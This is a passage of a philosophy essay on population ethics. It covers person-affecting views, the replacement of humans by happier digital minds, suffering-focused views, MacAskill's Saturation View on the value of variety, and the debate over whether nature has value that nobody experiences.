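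2. A life at 30 is still worth living. Depletion is therefore not worse for these people, since otherwise they would not have existed at all.
3. Depletion is better for people alive today.
4. So if an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, depletion is not worse than conservation.

Most people find this very hard to believe. Roberts has a reply that keeps the person-affecting idea. Take Harry, who is born two centuries after the community chooses depletion. When the community chose, nobody could have known which sperm would meet which egg, so Harry's chance of existing was minute under either policy. But if he did exist, he would be far better off under conservation. Depletion therefore gave him worse prospects, and in that sense it was worse for him.

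Roberts's reply works reasonably well for policies whose effects on conception nobody can foresee, but it helps much less when someone chooses directly between two possible beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it is less clear that parents act wrongly in having a child who could exist only with a genetic disorder. Designers of digital minds would constantly face direct choices about which beings to create. If they could use the same resources to build either an ecstatic mind or a barely contented one, their decision, rather than chance, would determine which came to exist, and Roberts's reply would not explain why they should build the happier one.

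### Amy, Bobby and a third option

Some philosophers accept that the designers may build either mind. They hold what Thornley calls narrow person-affecting views. On these views, a parent who must have one of two children may have Amy, whose life would be barely good at 1, instead of Bobby, whose life would be wonderful at 100. Thornley asks what happens when the parent can also have both:

| Option | Amy | Bobby |
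|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 1 | Never exists |
| Bobby alone | Never exists | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

Suppose it is still permissible for the parent to have only Amy. Having both children would be better for Amy, give Bobby a good life and leave the two equally well off, so it is hard to see what could justify having only Amy.

Suppose instead that the parent can have both children. If they do, Bobby's welfare falls from 100 to 10 so that Amy can have a mediocre life. Even the total view forbids this, because total welfare falls from 100 to 20. People often adopt person-affecting views because they don't want anyone to lose out for the sake of extra people, so it would be odd for such a view to allow this.

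The remaining possibility is that the parent must choose Bobby alone. But then the option of having both children makes it wrong to have only Amy, even though having both is also wrong. Thornley compares this to a story in which the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie rather than blueberry, then switches to blueberry when the waiter tells him there is also cherry.

Defenders of narrow views probably do best to accept this last result. They can explain it by saying that once the parent can have both children, Amy has a complaint if she is created at 1, because she could have had 10. Thornley objects that this complaint works against her, since it leads the parent not to create her. But a person-affecting theorist can answer that Amy loses nothing by not existing, as they already believed.

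A more serious objection is that such complaints seem to make it wrong to have twins. However the parents divide their time and money, each twin could have had slightly more. If these complaints count and the twins' happiness doesn't, the parents should have had neither. A defender could avoid this by saying that a good life cancels any complaint no larger than the welfare it contains. A twin with a welfare of 99 who could have had 100 would then have no valid complaint, while Amy, who has 1 and could have had 10, still would. This gives sensible answers about both families, but whether the parent may have Amy still depends on an option that the parent shouldn't take.

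Wide person-affecting views avoid the problem by requiring the parent to have Bobby whenever the choice is between him and Amy. In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham defends such a view and says it solves the non-identity problem and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

Thornley's objection to wide views uses two levers. Pulling the left one creates Amy at welfare level 1, and pulling the right one prevents Bobby from existing at level 100. If the levers are tied together, we can only pull both or neither, and a wide view forbids pulling both. But if the levers are separate, each pull seems permissible, because we may create Amy and we may decline to create Bobby. A wide view therefore implies either that tying the levers together makes a moral difference, or that someone who created Amy years ago must now create Bobby. Defenders can reply that people should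 often stick to a sensible plan, so past choices can matter. That is plausible for a parent who foresaw both decisions, but much less so for one who didn't. Bobby's life would be the same whatever had happened to Amy, so it is hard to say for whose sake the earlier choice should matter.

Copying minds raises another difficulty for person-affecting views. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley uses cases in which one person splits into two to argue that these views either face the same problems as their rivals or turn out not to be very person-affecting. Suppose a civilisation could reach Uniform bliss by copying one existing person 10,000 times. If the copies count as more life for her, a person-affecting view may favour making as many as possible, but if they count as new people, it will be neutral about making them.

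### Replacement by happier beings

Digital minds that get far more welfare than humans do from the same resources would resemble Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary being to which a utilitarian would have to sacrifice all of humanity. Shulman and Bostrom warn that ignoring the interests of such minds could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity. In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) calls these beings "supers" and asks whether someone who thinks only welfare has value can object to them replacing us.

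Hong assumes that the resources for one happy human life could sustain 10 supers, each with 100 times as much welfare. His principle of beneficent replacement is that any population containing a happy human is worse than an otherwise identical population with 10 such supers in the human's place. If we start with 100 humans, each with a welfare of 1, and make one swap at a time, we end with 1,000 supers and a total welfare of 100,000. If every swap is an improvement, this final population is better than every earlier one, including those in which humans and supers live together.

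The total view accepts the principle because each swap removes 1 unit of welfare and adds 1,000. The average view also accepts it, as does prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. For example, if we measure each being's contribution by the square root of its welfare, the human contributes 1, while the supers contribute 10 each and 100 together.

Strong person-affecting views reject the principle. A swap doesn't make the supers better off, because without it they would never have existed. But a future human who never exists is not worse off either, so these views can't say that the swap makes things worse. (The swaps concern who will exist in future. Killing people to make room for supers would obviously be worse for them.)

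Hong wants to say that replacing humanity entirely would be worse, and he thinks we can do so by giving priority to worse-off *groups*. One of his examples is a choice between a reserve that would give 100 polar bears 5 units of welfare each per year, and a shopping mall that would wipe out the bears but give 1,000 people 1 extra unit each. The mall produces twice as much welfare, yet many people would choose the reserve. To capture this, Hong adds up the welfare within each group, applies a function *g* that rises more and more slowly, and then adds the results:

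value = *g*(welfare of supers) + *g*(welfare of humans)

The more welfare a group already has, the less another unit counts. Suppose each 1% of resources produces either 1 unit of human welfare or 1,000 units for supers, and a function *g* converts each group's welfare into value. If humans receive *x*% and *g* is the square root, the total value is √*x* + √(1,000 × (100 − *x*)), which is highest when *x* is about 0.1. If *g* is the natural logarithm, an even split is best. With either function, replacing the last humans with supers lowers the total value.

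However, the protection is weak if *g* is the square root. Giving everything to the supers scores about 316.2, and the ideal division scores about 316.4, so losing every human would lower the score by only about one part in two thousand. The logarithm protects humans much better, but it is hard to justify preferring it without already assuming that humans should get a large share.

The protection can also disappear. Hong counts the welfare of a group's past members towards its total, because he wants past oppression to affect who has priority now. Humanity's total therefore includes the welfare of all past humans. With the square root, giving resources to future humans is worthwhile only if that past welfare is less than what 0.1% of the available resources could provide for new humans. In a civilisation that spans galaxies, past welfare would be far below this threshold. But if future lives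 were about as good as past ones, and the resources could support only a hundred times as many humans as have already lived, then under the formula it would be best to have no more humans.

The view's implications also depend on how we sort beings into groups. It reduces to the total view if humans and supers form one group, and to ordinary prioritarianism if every individual is a separate group, and both of these allow replacement. Hong suggests drawing lines where they help explain large differences in welfare, which would separate humans from supers. But if we could always compare populations with different groups, a society could raise its score by slightly mistreating its bald members, so that bald and non-bald people became separate groups. Hong therefore holds that we can't rank populations containing different groups as better or worse.

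On this view, Hong can say that a future in which supers replace humans is worse than one in which they share the resources, but not that it is worse than one in which nobody ever makes supers. He also couldn't object to replacing each human with supers of an entirely new group. He thinks this isn't really possible, because we would have to treat every new group in a completely different way. That seems less certain if designers can make each kind of mind as different from the others as they like. People who think replacing humanity would be a disaster probably need a reason other than welfare, such as the value of keeping what already exists.

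### When suffering counts for more

Other views also imply that we should be wary of filling the universe, but because of the misery it might contain. To compare these views, suppose a typical happy person has 9 units of pleasant experience and 1 of unpleasant, for a balance of +8. A small future contains 1,000 such people. A vast one contains a million of them, plus 100 people in constant agony, each with a balance of −100.

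| View | Empty future | Small and happy | Vast, with some agony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 0 | 8,000 | 7,990,000 |
| Suffering counts five times as much | 0 | 4,000 | 3,950,000 |
| Total view, but no happiness can outweigh agony | 0 | 8,000 | Worse than empty |
| Only suffering counts | 0 | −1,000 | −1,010,000 |

Giving suffering five times as much weight doesn't change the order. If suffering had more than nine times as much weight, even the small future would be worse than an empty one, because each happy person would subtract value.

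The view in the last row is negative utilitarianism. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that it would favour using a weapon that could painlessly kill every human being, since everyone would suffer at least a little if they lived. Mogensen notes that Smart's argument leaves out other animals, which would go on suffering without us. Strictly, the view favours ending all sentient life, which is hardly easier to accept.

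The philosopher David Benatar reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that pain makes existence worse than never existing, while pleasure doesn't make it better, because someone who never exists isn't deprived of anything. Even a blissful life with one mild pain would then be worse than never existing. Mogensen replies that, on Benatar's view, a life of faint pleasure and no pain is no worse than never existing. Most of us would prefer a much happier life with a brief pain to that one. If the happier life is better, it can't be worse than never existing either.

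The view that happiness can't outweigh agony has a stronger argument behind it. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, sets it out without endorsing it:

1. Some number of lives spent in excruciating agony would be worse than any number of lives that were just barely not worth living.
2. So even one agonised life is worse than any number of barely bad lives. Otherwise, some number of barely bad lives would be at least as bad as the one agonised life, and enough multiples of that number would be at least as bad as all the agonised lives in step 1.
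3. However many happy lives we add to a population, adding enough barely bad lives along with them makes the outcome worse overall.
4. One agonised life is worse than all those barely bad lives. So adding a single agonised life makes the outcome worse, however many happy lives come with it.

The argument assumes that we can rank any two populations, that these rankings are transitive and that unaffected lives make no difference. Giving up the first assumption doesn't help much, because several agonised lives, rather than one, may still outweigh any amount of happiness. Anyone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion has a reason to doubt step 1. If enough slightly good lives can add up to more than any number of wonderful ones, it is natural to think that enough slightly bad lives can add up to something worse than agony. Others may reject step 3, if they think some lives are good enough to justify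 any number of lives just below zero.

People sometimes support the conclusion with Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a room. Many readers sympathise with the citizens who leave. Mogensen thinks this is because the city wrongs the child by using it. When he imagines instead that the child lives in a distant country and the citizens could save the child only by giving up their own happiness, he no longer feels that their joy is too little to justify letting the suffering continue. His variation separates judgements about how the citizens treat the child from judgements about how good the world is, although other readers may react to it differently.

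Like negative utilitarianism, the threshold view seems to favour an empty future, because a large enough population will almost certainly include at least one life of agony. Its defenders could set the threshold so low that perhaps no life would ever reach it. But if one life in a trillion did, a supercluster with Bostrom's 10²³ people would contain 100 billion such lives. A very low threshold therefore helps least with the enormous futures that make the question important.

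They can also say that ranking an empty future higher doesn't permit anyone to bring it about, since murder would still be wrong. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* adds that someone could combine the threshold view with other principles about value, so that extinction would not be best overall. It also questions whether extinction must be bad, particularly if people chose not to have children. These replies address the objection that the view recommends killing everyone, but they don't help people who would think it a great loss if humanity peacefully came to an end.

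### What these views would build

If none of the beings in the four futures exists yet, a strong person-affecting view implies that none of those futures is better than another for the sake of its inhabitants. A civilisation that accepted this view would focus on the people it already had, and could leave the rest of the galaxy empty without doing anything wrong. It would still try to prevent extinction, because extinction would kill the people alive at the time. But Thornley points out that many rival views add another, perhaps much stronger, reason to prevent it, which is that huge numbers of people could go on to have good lives.

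Someone who accepts the asymmetry would also worry about Wild world, where many animals might have lives not worth living. If only suffering counts, Wild world is worse than an empty planet even if its animals feel more pleasure than suffering. Rich lives is also worse than an empty planet, because people who marry and quarrel will sometimes be unhappy. If the beings in Uniform bliss never felt any pain, that future would tie with an empty planet. Mogensen notes that negative utilitarians can also use happiness to break ties, which would make Uniform bliss better than an empty planet and the best of the four futures.

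## Variety of experience as a value

Under most of the theories so far, a future's value depends on how many beings it contains and how well off each one is. The 10,000 beings in Uniform bliss are all alike. If they had different characters and enjoyed different things, but were just as happy, the total, average and critical-level views would give that future the same score. Anyone who thinks the sameness itself makes Uniform bliss worse needs a theory that counts variety.

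### Why the usual theories favour copies

MacAskill and the philosopher Christian Tarsney have been developing one. MacAskill set it out in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft published by the research organisation of that name, which starts from two imagined worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives, hardly any two of them are much alike, and the best lives are only slightly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, the same number of people exist, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks that Variety is better, but two principles that almost all prominent theories accept imply the opposite:

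- Pareto: if two worlds contain the same beings, and in one of them somebody is better off and nobody is worse off, that world is better.
- Anonymity: if two worlds contain the same number of beings at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

Suppose the lives in Variety range from 95 to 100. In a third world, the same people live their different lives, but all at 100. This world is better than Variety by Pareto, and exactly as good as Homogeneity by Anonymity, because everyone in Homogeneity is also at 100. So Homogeneity is better than Variety.

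A civilisation that accepted this reasoning would look for the kind of life that produces the most welfare from given resources and then copy it as often as it could. For a hedonist that would be hedonium, but other theories of welfare have their own equivalents. One reader of Forethought's newsletter objects that people in Homogeneity would be badly deceived, since they would all remember friends who had never existed. On an objective-list or desire theory, they would be worse off than the people in Variety. The complaint about the example is fair, but a designer could meet it by copying whole communities, including the friends.

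### Whether a second copy counts

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences (Duplication) or share one (Unification). If Unification is true, copying a blissful mind adds no bliss as long as the copies stay in identical states. If the beings in Uniform bliss are always in identical states, their total pleasure would then be that of one being, 10, compared with 8,000 for Rich lives, so even a hedonist would prefer Rich lives.

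Bostrom argues for Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would do no harm, because the copy would add no pain. The universe may be infinite, in which case chance has produced every possible human brain state somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause pain or pleasure, since every experience already exists. It would also imply that your brain might produce experiences only between 10:32 and 10:34 tonight, because at all other times it matches some brain in a distant galaxy.

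He also argues that counting identical experiences only once would remove a reason to trust scientific measurements. In an infinite universe, some observers misread the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 kelvin when it is really 2.7. We can trust our own reading because correct readings are far more common than mistaken ones. If identical experiences counted only once, correct readings would no longer be more common.

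Duplicated minds aren't always easy to count. Bostrom imagines taking a computer that runs a conscious mind and splitting each of its wires lengthwise with a sheet of insulation. Once the insulation is complete, there are two computers and two streams of experience. He argues that in some intermediate cases the number of experiences is fractional. A civilisation counting its digital minds would therefore have to consider how the hardware works as well as how many programs are running.

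In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill says he tried basing his theory on Unification, the view that an exact copy of a life adds no value, and gave up. Under Unification, a copy that sees a slightly different shade of blue in the background still adds its full value, so the best future contains an immense number of nearly identical lives. That future is still a monoculture in every way that bothered him. On his own theory, two blissful copies are much better than one, and each further copy or near-copy adds a little less.

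### Arguments for variety

People may prefer Variety without valuing variety for its own sake. Different kinds of people make different discoveries, so variety could be good only as a means to those discoveries. It is also a sensible hedge for anyone unsure what makes a life good, since a future with many kinds of life is more likely to include some of the right kind. MacAskill accepts both points, but Homogeneity still seems worse to him after he allows for them.

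MacAskill asks us to imagine a moment of falling in love that is more wonderful than anything anyone has ever felt. Nobody ever has this experience, because the same resources can produce a very slightly better one, and the whole world consists of repetitions of that better experience. MacAskill feels that this is a tremendous loss. A commenter on *The Saturation View: some responses* replies that this feeling could come from the usefulness of new experiences, which the example does not rule out.

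The Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains technologists, explains that usefulness more fully in *Optimization and its Discontents*. It draws on Mill's idea that people learn through "experiments in living" which lives are worth living, and concludes that people need variety to discover what is valuable. This is a good reason for any civilisation we can foresee to avoid settling on one kind of life. But if variety matters only for discovery, a civilisation that had finished discovering what was good would have no reason to preserve variety.

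MacAskill also appeals to what we want within a life. He thinks most people who could live for an extraordinarily long time would choose many different wonderful experiences over repeating their single best moment forever, even if they knew they would never get bored. Some utilitarians hold that we should judge an outcome as if we were going to live through every life in it, one after another. On that approach, a preference for variety within a life carries over to variety between lives.

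The preference for variety within a life may depend on what is repeated. *Population ethics and the value of variety*, an online discussion, tests this with cases of amnesia. Eating the same ice cream twice, and forgetting the first time, seems about twice as good as eating it once. This seems less clear for seeing a great film twice, and a musician who writes a song, forgets it and writes the same song again seems to have suffered something awful. The examples suggest that we care most about variety in what people create. An objective-list theorist could explain this by saying that the second song adds little achievement, without having to value variety between pleasures.

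MacAskill makes a similar point about Michelangelo's *David*, which seems more valuable than any of its replicas, and about the first journey to the South Pole, which seems a greater achievement than the thousandth. He suggests that lives and experiences may work the same way. Not everyone will accept that this reasoning extends to people. In the discussion about amnesia, one commenter imagines a choice between rescuing 11 identical people and rescuing 10 different ones. The 11 would say that there is one more of them, and each would want to live just as much as if the others didn't exist.

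### Copied colonies

*Valuing Diversity* (Livermore 2024) tests the value of variety on whole societies, so the friendships in its example are real. In the example, a civilisation sends ships carrying frozen embryos to other stars. Robots raise the first generation, and each ship becomes a permanent colony of about a million people. Under the Identical Plan, every ship carries the same million embryos, which is much easier to arrange, so the civilisation can send many more ships. Under the Unique Plan, it sends fewer ships, but each has a different population.

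Livermore then removes the practical advantages of variety. He stipulates that the Identical Plan leads to more colonies overall, even though different colonies are less likely to fail for the same reason. He also stipulates that the colonists don't mind knowing that near-copies of themselves are pursuing the same projects elsewhere, which might otherwise make their own projects seem pointless. The Identical Plan therefore produces more welfare. If it still seems worse in some way, that supports what he calls heteric welfarism, from the Greek for "different". On this view, only beings with experiences matter, but a world is better, other things being equal, when their experiences are more varied.

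The case may not persuade everyone who objects to Uniform bliss. A commenter on MacAskill's replies thinks many copies of an improved Earth would not obviously be worse than a more varied future. Each colony contains a million different people, which may satisfy someone who mainly dislikes thin and repetitive lives.

Heteric welfarism gives us a reason to prevent the extinction of animals that experience the world in unusual ways. It also implies that the extinction of the Neanderthals was a grave loss. But it gives no weight to plants for their own sake, and it can support creating new kinds of mind as much as preserving existing species. It can also conflict with equal respect for people. Suppose a medicine can save either some members of a small, rare culture or the same number of people from a large, uniform one. Valuing variety gives us a reason to save the first group. Livermore suggests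 that equal respect might matter more in this case, and that variety is a stronger consideration when we are deciding whom to bring into existence.

He suggests measuring diversity with an index introduced by the economist Martin Weitzman. We start with any member of a set, then repeatedly add the remaining member closest to any already included. The score is the sum of these closest distances, so an exact copy adds 0. Suppose two ant species are 1 apart and a primate is 10 from each. The two ants together score 1, one ant and the primate score 10, and all three score 11.

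The procedure, as Livermore describes it, can wrongly lower the score when we add a new kind of experience. For example, three kinds at a distance of 1 from one another score 2. If we add a fourth exactly in the middle, about 0.58 from each of the others, the score falls to about 1.73. It is also unclear what distance between experiences means. We can say that a horse's experience is closer to a cat's than to an octopus's, but nobody knows how to put numbers on these distances.

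We also have to decide whether to value variety among lives or among experiences. If Abe, Betty and Caleb each have experiences X, Y and Z, their lives are identical. If Betty instead has X, Y and Y, and Caleb has X, Z and Z, all three lives differ, although each experience still occurs three times. Livermore prefers to count lives, because it is hard to separate one experience from the rest of a life. MacAskill leans towards counting experiences, because counting lives would favour helping people with unusual lives over ordinary people who are worse off.

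### The Saturation View

MacAskill's theory combines welfare and variety in one formula. He pictures all the possible kinds of experience as a colour wheel, with similar kinds close together and lamps above it. An experience sends current to the lamp over its own point and to the lamps nearby. More current makes a lamp brighter, but by less and less, and there is a brightness no lamp can reach. In the Forethought draft, the theory has these parts:

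1. Every experience has a type, which is its qualitative character, such as joy or awe, or seeing or hearing. How good the experience is does not form part of its type.
2. A distance represents how different any two types are.
3. A good experience adds intensity to its own type in proportion to its welfare, and can add some to similar types.
4. A function φ turns the intensity at each type into illumination. It always rises, but each extra unit of intensity adds less than the one before, and it never passes an upper limit.
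5. Bad experiences produce negative illumination in the same way. The value of a world is its positive illumination minus its negative illumination.

In symbols, V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s). Here I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the positive and negative intensities at type *s*, C(s) is the most value that type can contribute, and μ measures how much of the wheel each group of types takes up. MacAskill assumes that C adds up to a finite total, so the value of every world lies between fixed upper and lower limits.

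The theory violates Pareto and Anonymity in general, but satisfies versions of them that apply when the types of experience stay the same. Under this version of Pareto, a world improves if everyone in it becomes better off and their experiences are otherwise of the same kinds as before.

### A model with nine cells

MacAskill illustrates the theory with a three-by-three grid. Each outer cell represents a kind of experience with a welfare of at least 0.01 above or below zero, and the centre cell represents experiences closer to zero than that. The intensity of an outer kind spreads equally over its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally, so a corner kind reaches four cells and an edge kind six. The intensity of the centre kind stays in its own cell. The function is φ(x) = x/(x + 1).

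Suppose two beings of the top-left kind have +3 and +5. Together they add 2 units of intensity to each of four cells. A being of the top-middle kind has +6, which adds 1 unit to each of six cells, including those four. Four cells now have an intensity of 3 and two have an intensity of 1, so the positive illumination is 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. A being of another corner kind has −4, which adds 1 unit of negative intensity to each of four cells and subtracts 4 × 0.5 = 2. The world's value is 4 − 2 = 2.

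A world with only one kind of being can never have a value above 6, however many copies it contains, but a world with beings of every kind can approach 9. In this model, a large enough Variety is therefore better than Homogeneity.

The model also avoids the Mere Addition Paradox. We start with 10⁴⁹ beings of each outer kind, all at +10, which gives a value just below 9. We then make them all slightly happier and add 10¹⁰⁰ beings at +0.001. The value rises a little, so this step is an improvement under the model. The next step replaces this mixed population with one in which everyone is equal, total welfare is higher, and every life is barely good. But barely good experiences can add value only in the centre cell, so the new world is worth less than 1. MacAskill thinks that more equality and more welfare make a world better if its types stay the same, but here the types have to change because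 there are no barely good versions of the outer kinds.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

The upper limit also changes how the theory treats risk. A theory is fanatical if it ranks even the tiniest chance of some sufficiently good outcome, with nothing otherwise, above the certainty of an excellent one. The total view is fanatical when we combine it with expected value, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. Uniform bliss for certain is worth 100,000. A one-in-a-billion chance of a future worth 10¹⁵ has an expected value of a million, so on the total view a civilisation should take the gamble, although it would almost certainly end up with nothing.

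It is hard to say where such gambles stop being reasonable. MacAskill imagines a series of trades, each of which multiplies the welfare in a good outcome by ten and its probability by 0.999. Each trade seems worth taking, but after 50,000 of them the chance of the good outcome is about 2 in 10²².

On the Saturation View, value has an upper limit, so a certain outcome of value *B* is better than any gamble that yields nothing if it fails and whose chance of success is less than *B* divided by that limit. In the nine-cell model, where the limit is 9, a certain world worth 4.5 is better than any gamble with less than an even chance of success. The theory also gives a reason to stop accepting lower odds in exchange for more welfare, since at some point the only way to get ten times as much welfare is to add more of what is already abundant.

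A reader of Forethought's newsletter asks why there should be a limit at all, since a logarithm also gives diminishing returns but keeps rising forever. With a logarithm, the Repugnant Conclusion would return, though only at far larger populations. MacAskill answers that there are only so many valuable kinds of experience to realise. A limit on each kind would not be enough if there were infinitely many kinds, because the total could still grow without end, so he must also assume that all the limits add up to something finite. He says one could defend this assumption on independent grounds or because it leads to an attractive theory.

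### Variety in the four futures

We can score the four futures with a simplified version of the theory. It gives each kind of being its own cell, lets nothing spread to other cells, and applies x/(x + 1) to the total pleasure of each kind. It also treats a being's whole life as a single experience.

| Future | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform bliss | One kind with 100,000 | About 1 |
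| Rich lives | 1,000 kinds with 8 each | About 889 |
| Vast and modest | One kind with 80,000 | About 1 |
| Wild world | 100 human kinds with 8 each, and 1,000 species with 100*w* each | About −891.5 (at *w* = −0.5) to +1,069 (at *w* = +0.5) |

Rich lives does far better than Uniform bliss, even though the scores count only pleasure. Wild world does better still if its animals have more than 0.04 units of pleasure each, because it contains more kinds of being than any other future. Whether *w* is positive matters much more than its exact size. At +0.1, Wild world scores about 998. If *w* is below about −0.001, it is worse than an empty planet.

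These results depend a lot on how quickly extra pleasure of the same kind loses value. Suppose each kind can contribute up to 10,000 instead of 1, so that the function is 10,000x/(x + 10,000). Uniform bliss then scores about 9,091, Vast and modest about 8,889 and Rich lives only about 7,994. MacAskill prefers a version in which diminishing returns set in very late, perhaps after trillions of trillions of trillions of copies. Under that version, futures as small as these four would score almost exactly as they do on the total view, with Uniform bliss first. Sameness would noticeably lower a future's value only at far larger scales, such as in monocultures that fill galaxies.

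MacAskill points out that, at that larger scale, a future full of joyful and very different human lives could still achieve only a small fraction of the value possible on this theory if it contained no minds unlike ours. He also thinks people might need to coordinate to achieve variety. If everyone chose the best life for themselves, they might all choose the same one, even if they would prefer a more varied world.

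### Torture where there is already torture

The theory has much more trouble with suffering. Suppose a world already contains 7,000 beings of one kind, each in agony at −10. In the simplified version, creating 7,000 more of them lowers the world's value by only about 0.000007, while creating one being of a new kind, at +0.01, raises it by about 0.01. The theory therefore implies that doing both would improve the world.

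MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem, and regards very bad worlds as the strongest argument against his view. A forum commenter on *The Saturation View* points out that the torture is no less bad for the victim when others have suffered something similar. Another, on *The Saturation View: some responses*, suggests that suffering in factory farms, and perhaps animal suffering in general, would also count for less than people often assume if animals' experiences vary less than ours do. Bostrom's argument about copying a brain in pain applies here too. Torturing someone seems no more acceptable when a copy of them is already being tortured elsewhere.

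An obvious solution is to apply the theory only to good experiences and let suffering add up without limit. MacAskill replies that this brings fanaticism back, because a civilisation would have to give up a near-certain utopia to avoid a minute chance of sufficiently great suffering. He adds that any theory that limits how bad an outcome can be, and uses expected value, can let a small benefit outweigh vast suffering. Suppose you think the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or already full of suffering. A policy would add one barely good life if it is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it is full. Under such a theory, this policy can be better than doing nothing.

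This shows that the problem is hard to avoid, but it doesn't make the result easier to accept. MacAskill can make the result rarer by having diminishing returns set in very late. But the total view avoids it completely, because it never gives suffering less weight when there is more of it. Someone who finds fanaticism less disturbing than giving torture less weight therefore has a reason to keep the total view.

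MacAskill is less sure whether varied suffering is worse than uniform suffering. He weakly thinks a hell with a different torture for each person is worse than one where everyone suffers the same torture, but his readers disagreed. Livermore would value variety only among good experiences, and count suffering the same whether it is common or rare. MacAskill says his theory could treat all suffering as one type. But in the simplified scoring, a thousand miserable species would then subtract at most 1 in total, unless suffering had a much higher limit than any kind of pleasure.

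### Drab lives and rollercoaster lives

Vast and modest scores only 1 because its beings are all alike. If its 400,000 beings were all of different kinds, still at +0.2, it would score about 66,667, 75 times the score of Rich lives. Valuing variety therefore does not by itself avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. The full theory has to add "low-welfare confinement", the assumption that barely good experiences can light up only a limited part of the wheel.

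Critics say MacAskill chose this assumption to get the result he wanted. One commenter on *The Saturation View* calls it an "ad hoc mathematical patch" and thinks barely good lives could just as easily be more varied than excellent ones. MacAskill partly agrees, saying the structure of the wheel can reflect our considered judgements about which variety is worth having. But if we arrange the wheel so that drab lives count for little, the theory doesn't give us a new reason to think they do.

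His other, more informative defence is that some experiences, such as creative insight or a sense of the sublime, may not come in barely good versions, while he sees no reason to think that many kinds exist only at welfare levels near zero. Livermore, who does not rely on this assumption, suspects that people reject the Repugnant Conclusion partly because they picture a huge number of identical lives. Livermore thinks it less obvious that a huge population of very different, barely good lives would be worse than a small, happy one.

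A limit on barely good experiences may not limit barely good lives. A life could contain falling in love, great discoveries and terrible pain, and be barely good overall. Parfit called these rollercoaster lives. If the theory counts experiences, a large enough population of such lives can be better than a smaller population of excellent ones. MacAskill accepts this because he doesn't find it repugnant, and says he is commissioning research on whether other people do.

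A later commenter on *The Saturation View* takes the objection further. If conscious computations can be arbitrarily complicated, there may be infinitely many different experiences. Complicated lives in which great joy slightly outweighs great suffering could then keep adding value, and the Very Repugnant Conclusion would return. The formal theory blocks this by fixing a finite total in advance. But if the number of kinds of experience is unlimited, most of them must count for almost nothing, and the theory needs a reason for this.

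### Better for nobody

The theory also makes the value of a life depend on what exists elsewhere. If the universe is infinite and contains every kind of experience infinitely often, every point on the wheel may already be at its maximum intensity, so nothing we do could make the world better or worse. MacAskill could accept this, but he leans towards measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities. Helping someone would then improve the world by an infinitely small amount.

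In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, Thornley objects to the starting point itself, because he thinks Homogeneity is obviously better than Variety. He argues that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes somebody's life worse without making anyone else's better. We could tell that person that the universe is now more varied, but nobody in it benefits from the variety.

MacAskill replies that we accept similar losses within a life. Someone who chooses many different experiences over one repeated moment makes some moments less good than they could have been, but her life as a whole is better. However, she benefits from that better life, whereas nobody lives all the lives in Variety. In response, MacAskill suggests that, morally speaking, we may all be living one life, though he calls this a poetic way of putting it. Anyone who thinks the boundaries between people matter will reject the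 suggestion.

His other reply does not depend on that idea. The claim that Variety is better was always about the pattern of value in the world, not about what is good for each person in it. Livermore notes that equality raises the same issue, because reducing the welfare of the best-off can make a world more equal without helping anyone. MacAskill points out that if a world can be better only if it is better for somebody, we must also give up the idea that art, knowledge or the natural environment has value beyond its effect on welfare.

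## Whether nature has value that nobody experiences

If a world can be better without being better for anyone, a forest might be good even if nothing in it, or anywhere else, ever has an experience. Under theories that count only welfare, or only the variety of experience, such a forest has no value. Philosophers who disagree have mostly argued from imaginary cases in which nobody is left to benefit. These cases are easy to misjudge. A reader may picture birds in the forest, enjoy picturing it, or dislike the person who cuts it down, and any of these could explain the reader's judgment even if the forest has no value of its own.

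### Moore's two worlds

Henry Sidgwick held that, on reflection, nothing is good unless it has some relation to human existence, or at least to consciousness or feeling. He thought nobody would consider it rational to create beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it, even though people call landscapes good because they are beautiful.

In 1903, G. E. Moore argued that it is rational to value beauty that nobody experiences. In *The Last Man*, Lamb (2018) recounts how Moore asked his readers to imagine two worlds that no human being has ever seen or ever could see. One is as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers, trees and stars in perfect proportion. The other is a heap of filth that contains whatever disgusts us most. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist. He agreed that people enjoying it would make it better still, but held that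 its existence alone added some value.

Moore excludes human observers from both his imagined worlds but doesn't mention animals. A bird that enjoyed the trees would supply the consciousness that Sidgwick required for value, so neither world should contain animals.

It is much harder to exclude our own feelings. We have to picture the worlds to compare them, and one is far more pleasant to picture than the other. Our disgust probably evolved to keep us away from disease, and a dung beetle might prefer the world we find unpleasant. Moore's example also can't distinguish valuing beauty from valuing something else about nature. A better test might compare a lifeless world of glittering crystals with a world of foul grey slime that has evolved into thousands of species. People who prefer the crystals may value beauty, but people who prefer the slime must value something else.

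The example also has the same freebie problem as the experience machine, because even a reader who is almost sure that only experience matters gives up nothing by choosing the beautiful world.

Moore himself lost confidence in the example. Later in the same book he called the value of unseen beauty negligible compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. By 1942 he thought no state of affairs could be good unless somebody was having an experience. This doesn't refute his original judgement, but it suggests it is not very stable.

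### Routley's last man

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man alive after the collapse of the world system. The man sets about killing every other living thing, animal or plant, and does it painlessly. Routley used the example against a principle that he thought lay at the core of Western ethics:

1. People may do whatever they want, as long as they don't harm others and aren't likely to harm themselves irreparably.
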